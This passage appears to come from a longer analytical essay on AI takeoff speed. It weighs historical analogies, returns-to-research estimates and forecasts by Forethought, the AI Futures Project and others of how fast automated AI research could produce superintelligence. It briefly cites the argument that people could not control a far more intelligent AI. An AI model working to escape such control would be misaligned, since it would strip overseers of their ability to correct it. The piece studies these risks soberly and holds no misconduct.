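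General systems went from an hour's work to two days' work in about thirteen months. This is quick, but it isn't a crossing of the human range like the one in chess, because the same engineer can do both an hour-long task and a two-day one. A longer horizon means that a model can do more of a competent person's job by itself, but it doesn't show where the model stands between that person and the best in the field. The tasks are also mostly about software, and a model that fails half of them would be unreliable at work.

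The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a broader set of tests. Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists that model at 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index compares models with one another and has no mark at human level, so it can show how fast they improve but not when they enter or leave the human range. The scores have climbed fairly steadily, with no sign so far of a leap like AlphaGo's in Go. People still direct most of this progress, although AIs do a growing share of the work.

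A general system won't pass the human level on a single date, because different skills pass it at different times. Pocket calculators beat everybody at long division decades ago. Machines became the best draughts players 23 years before they became the best Go players, even though both are board games with simple rules. A general AI's crossing could take decades if measured from the first skill to the last, or days if measured only for the last skill the AI needed to do research without people.

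### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the evolution of human intelligence. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, and animals have had brains for about a hundred times as long. Human and chimpanzee brains are still alike in design, though ours are about four times as large. Yet people have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. If such a small change in design had such a large effect, a modest improvement to an AI might also have a large effect.

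Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which chimpanzees are good at, and not for the ability to do science or build machines. When conditions began to reward tool use and learning from others, those abilities improved quickly because there had been little selection for them before. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to miss an easy and enormous improvement, and Christiano expects AI to become useful gradually. Yudkowsky could answer that people had been trying to write good Go programs for decades before AlphaGo and had still missed something.

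The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of brains from the effect of accumulated knowledge. Humans had brains of roughly the modern size for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and someone who grew up alone in a forest would not invent much. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut comes from knowledge that people built up and passed on. Language models already learn from that knowledge, so a human-level AI wouldn't gain it again by becoming slightly smarter.

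Even if the analogy holds, it supports only the claim that a small change can have a large effect, and it doesn't show how long the change would take in AI. Six million years is about 240,000 human generations. An AI that needed that many rounds of improvement and completed one a day would take more than 650 years, but no engineer would search as blindly as evolution does.

### Hanson's growth eras

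Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) divides the human past into eras of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. The number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years. After people took up farming, the economy doubled about every 900 years, and since the industrial revolution it has doubled about every 15 years. The move to farming multiplied the growth rate by roughly 250, and the move to industry multiplied it by roughly 60.

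If another such step came, Hanson expected the world economy to double every one to four weeks or so, and he thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months, so his range is faster than these round numbers imply.) At his rates, a thousandfold increase takes between ten weeks and ten months, which is very fast for an economy but inside the band that Yudkowsky thought an AI would miss.

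The series has only two steps, which is very little evidence for predicting a third. The early growth rates are also estimates, because no counts of forager populations exist. And the doubling time of the world economy doesn't measure how long an AI would take to cross the human range. The economy could start doubling every month long after machines had passed the best human researchers, if factories and power stations took years to catch up. It could also start well before then, if many machines of ordinary ability did most of the work.

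Yudkowsky distrusted generalisations from human experience, including this series, since foragers, farmers and factory workers all had much the same brains. That is a fair reason to doubt that the next era must resemble the earlier ones, but it is equally a reason not to use them to argue that the next transition will take a week. Hanson's history does show that growth can speed up by a factor of 60 or more and then settle at a new steady rate, without dying out or exploding.

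## Forecasts of how long the passage would take

Since 2025 several groups have modelled AI research itself, using the current pace of progress and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so forecasters no longer need to start from a prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. Some also use AIs' past crossings of the human range. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its estimate of how fast AIs learn to choose good experiments on how quickly they passed through the human range on other measures.

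### How much progress a doubling of research brings

Much of this work builds on an argument Eth and Davidson made for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that once AIs do all the AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Progress would speed up only if doubling the number of AI researchers more than doubled the efficiency of the software.

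The returns ratio, λ/β, measures this. As in the growth equation, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. A ratio of 1.4 means 1.4 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. Many papers call this ratio r, but it differs from the exponent r in dA/dt = kA^r, which equals 1 + λ − β. Both are 1 when λ equals β, and they are close to each other when β is near 1.

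To estimate the ratio, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for three subfields of AI. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and a ratio above 1 would mean that progress speeds up. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

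The data have problems that the intervals may not cover. Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Companies were also buying far more chips during those years, so some of the apparent return to research may have come from the extra chips. That would make the ratio too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, which would make the ratio too low.

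The separate values of λ and β also look odd. Averaged over the three subfields, β is 1.01 and λ is 1.40, well above its usual maximum of 1. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The growth in chips may be inflating λ too.

### From the returns ratio to a number of months

Chan and colleagues use these averages to work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation:

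1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 31%.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for software improvements in training.
4. After nearly nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today. A year's worth at today's pace then takes five weeks.

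If λ were 1 and the returns ratio stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months instead of 17.

This figure, the paper's main one for duration, covers the period from when AIs do all AI research to when progress is ten times as fast. That end point could come before or after AI surpasses people at everything else, so the figure doesn't measure how long the passage to superhuman intelligence would take. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as compressing years of advances into "months or less", but says the size and duration of any speedup remain uncertain.

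Extending the same calculation to a thousandfold gain in efficiency, with β held at 1.01, shows how much the returns ratio matters:

| Returns ratio | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.38 (lowest end of the three intervals) | 52 years |
| 0.73 | 10 years |
| 1 | 3.8 years |
| 1.39 (from the averages) | 18 months |
| 3.21 (highest end of the three intervals) | 6 months |

Every row gives a time between a week and a century. No returns ratio could bring the time below a week, because the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

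The 4.5-month figure comes from a period when people directed most of the research, and the pace could jump once AIs take over. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers there might be. OpenAI can generate around 10^13 tokens a day, and AIs working on research tasks of up to eight hours use about 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for uncertainty, compared with the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies.

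If λ were 1.40, the equation would give an unbelievable forecast for a company that went from 2,000 researchers to 2 million. Progress would be about 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take 12 minutes. The paper warns that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are. Training runs can also last three months or more, and the paper found no direct evidence on how much they would slow progress.

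The 17-month figure leaves out both the jump in pace at full automation and the training runs. With the average returns ratio, a thousandfold gain would take a week if the pace jumped 77-fold. So whether the passage could take less than a week depends mainly on the size of that jump, which nobody has measured.

### Forethought's estimates of speed and size

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume an initial jump in which full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. They combine this with a range of returns ratios and a guess at how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time. A year of progress means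 a year at the recent pace, including gains from both chips and software.

Even with a 32-fold jump, the thousandfold gain in the table would take 17 days at the average returns ratio. Making three years of progress in a week would require an average pace more than 150 times the recent one.

The limits of software mostly affect how far an intelligence explosion goes. Davidson and Houlden estimated these limits by asking various people how much more efficient software could become than the brain. In the comments on LessWrong, one of the two accepted that the uncertainty was much wider than the range in their model, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

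AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The most likely loops are also the slowest, because they require new factories. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that progress would accelerate but doubt that it would do so within months.

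Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research at once, along with the extra research funding that a larger economy provides. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which quantities in the model become infinite. Automating that 5% strengthens the feedback from other technologies. They describe the simulation as simple, and they give six years as a single result without a probability range.

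Ord points out that models like these, which measure efficiency, describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold gain lets a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability, but together they can't necessarily do what a genius could. He considers such models something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. That bound applies to overall progress and doesn't give a date on which an AI becomes transhuman.

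### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, defines the passage as starting with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The passage ends with a superintelligence, an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. The starting point is partly below human level, because an automated coder may still be worse than people at choosing what to research.

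In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the AIs' effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the last. By December 2025, the project had replaced this with a model of "research taste", the ability to choose directions and experiments and learn from the results. In the new model's median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about three months under the old assumption and 26 months under the new one.

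The actual forecast is faster than that because chip supplies grow, but the parameters are very uncertain. In 38% of the simulations, taste improves enough to make each doubling quicker than the last. The outcomes range from a takeoff that lasts months from the point when AI matches the best human researchers, to an intelligence explosion that slows down until the company gets more chips.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, published odds for how long the passage from automated coder to superintelligence would take. With his parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that it would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chipmaking and the wider economy. That adjustment moved the median from more than three years to between one and three.

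Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, made similar adjustments but trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when AI would arrive. In the model, an earlier arrival tends to go with a faster takeoff. He suspected that a later arrival might instead lead to a faster takeoff, because far more chips would be available by then. He also expected little evidence about takeoff speeds to emerge during 2026, and thought disputes about how to build the model mattered more than better estimates of its parameters.

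In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added to the forecast the time needed to train a new model before a company can use better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have missed similar delays. Early results from an outside test of research taste also led Lifland to assume slightly faster progress in that skill.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in that update, set a minimum time in a quarter of his simulations to allow for delays missing from the model. In those simulations, going from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes at least six months. To allow for faster chip production, he also capped this time at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability. These limits are guesses, but they make very short and very long times less likely,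 whereas Yudkowsky thought the time would probably be one or the other.

The update also tied the start of the passage to how much faster AI makes companies' programmers, which the companies can measure. Kokotajlo put this speedup at two times in August 2026 and expected an automated coder when it reached about 20 times. If the gain above normal speed keeps doubling every five months, as he estimated, the passage would begin after about 21 months, in spring 2028. All three forecasters assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

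### What researchers expect

Other forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers rather than from models. In Vincent Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty. In 2022, AI Impacts asked a similar question about machines vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

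These answers are older than most of the evidence in the models, and survey answers about AI depend a lot on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which academics' median date for AGI was 2047 when it was defined as machines beating people at every task, but 2116 when it was defined as machines being able to do every job. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so many respondents can't have had a settled view.

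More recent interviews don't settle how long the passage would take. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI would gradually move from assisting with research to doing it, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers see unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but they also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress.

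### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom since 2008

Yudkowsky came to rely less on the timescale argument. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) concentrates on how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting its intelligence in itself, which is close to what the returns ratio measures. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central argument is that people couldn't control an AI far more intelligent than themselves, which could be true whether the AI took a week or ten years to become that intelligent.

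Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained, so such a takeoff is slow only compared with one that takes days. The definition measures economic growth, not how long an AI takes to pass from human-level to superhuman intelligence, though Christiano expected the AIs of those four years to be useful enough to cause the growth.

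When the two men discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that output would give so much warning. Regulation stops much of the economy from adopting new technology quickly, so an AI could become dangerous before it had built many houses or cured many patients. This is a good objection to using output to time AI progress, but it doesn't show that the progress would take days. Several years of rapid progress inside AI companies could also have little effect on world output.

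Bostrom's 2014 case for a fast or moderate takeoff treated the rate of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. It described several ways the difficulty could be low, such as a project lacking only one key insight. James Fodor criticised the book in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018 and found the case for a rapid takeoff poorly supported. Describing ways improvement could be easy does not show that any of them is likely.

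The newer estimates give rough values for the terms in Bostrom's fraction. With β at about 1, each doubling of efficiency makes the next improvement about twice as hard to find, so the difficulty isn't low. An explosion would require research effort to grow faster than this difficulty, as the disputed value of λ implies it would. On these numbers, Bostrom's expectation of a takeoff in months or years still looks reasonable, but more because AIs could supply so much research effort than because improvement is easy.

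### How much probability falls between a week and a century

The forecasts measure different passages, so their durations can't be averaged:

| Forecast | From | To | Main inputs | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Researchers' judgment | 2 to 30 years | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | More than 3 years of extra progress | Initial jump, returns ratio, limits of software | Under a year | 60% for 3 years' progress in a year, 20% for 10 |
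| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Coding, research taste, chips | 1 to 3 years | 30% under a year, 60% under 3 |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other research automated | Infinite output | Feedback between fields, economic growth | Within 6 years | None given |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | Progress ten times as fast | Returns ratio, current pace | About 17 months | None given for the duration |

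In the survey, roughly 65% of the probability falls between two and thirty years, entirely within the band that Yudkowsky thought an AI's takeoff would fall outside. Lifland puts 30% between one and three years. Nearly all of his 30% for less than a year also falls within the band, since the fastest takeoffs in the December model last months. His total for the band is therefore about 60%, before counting takeoffs of between three years and a century. Davidson and Houlden's odds don't separate days from months, so a probability for the band can't be calculated from them.

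Under the log-uniform prior from the Planck time to the age of the universe, the band had a 6.1% chance. Raising that to 60% requires evidence about 23 times as likely if the passage time falls inside the band as if it falls outside. The forecasters would say they have such evidence, and most of it rests on three assumptions. They take the starting pace from recent progress, which makes the first doubling last months. They assume experiments and training will continue to take time, so a larger workforce can't shorten a round to minutes. They also expect companies to keep adding chips when software progress slows, which removes much of the chance of a passage longer than a century.

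Yudkowsky could object to the starting pace as he did to Hanson's growth rates, because it comes mostly from research directed by people. The objection is weaker than it was in 2008, because AIs now do much of the work at the companies whose progress the forecasters measure, and that progress still takes months. But the objection applies fully to the jump at full automation, which the forecasters have had to guess.

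The agreement among the forecasts is also weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Davidson helped write three of them, and Eth, who wrote the 2025 argument with him, also helped write the September 2026 paper. Most of the models rely on the same few measurements of how fast software has improved. If training a new model stopped being necessary, or if a million AI researchers were even a hundred times as productive as a few thousand people, most of these forecasts would overestimate how long the passage would take, for the same reason.
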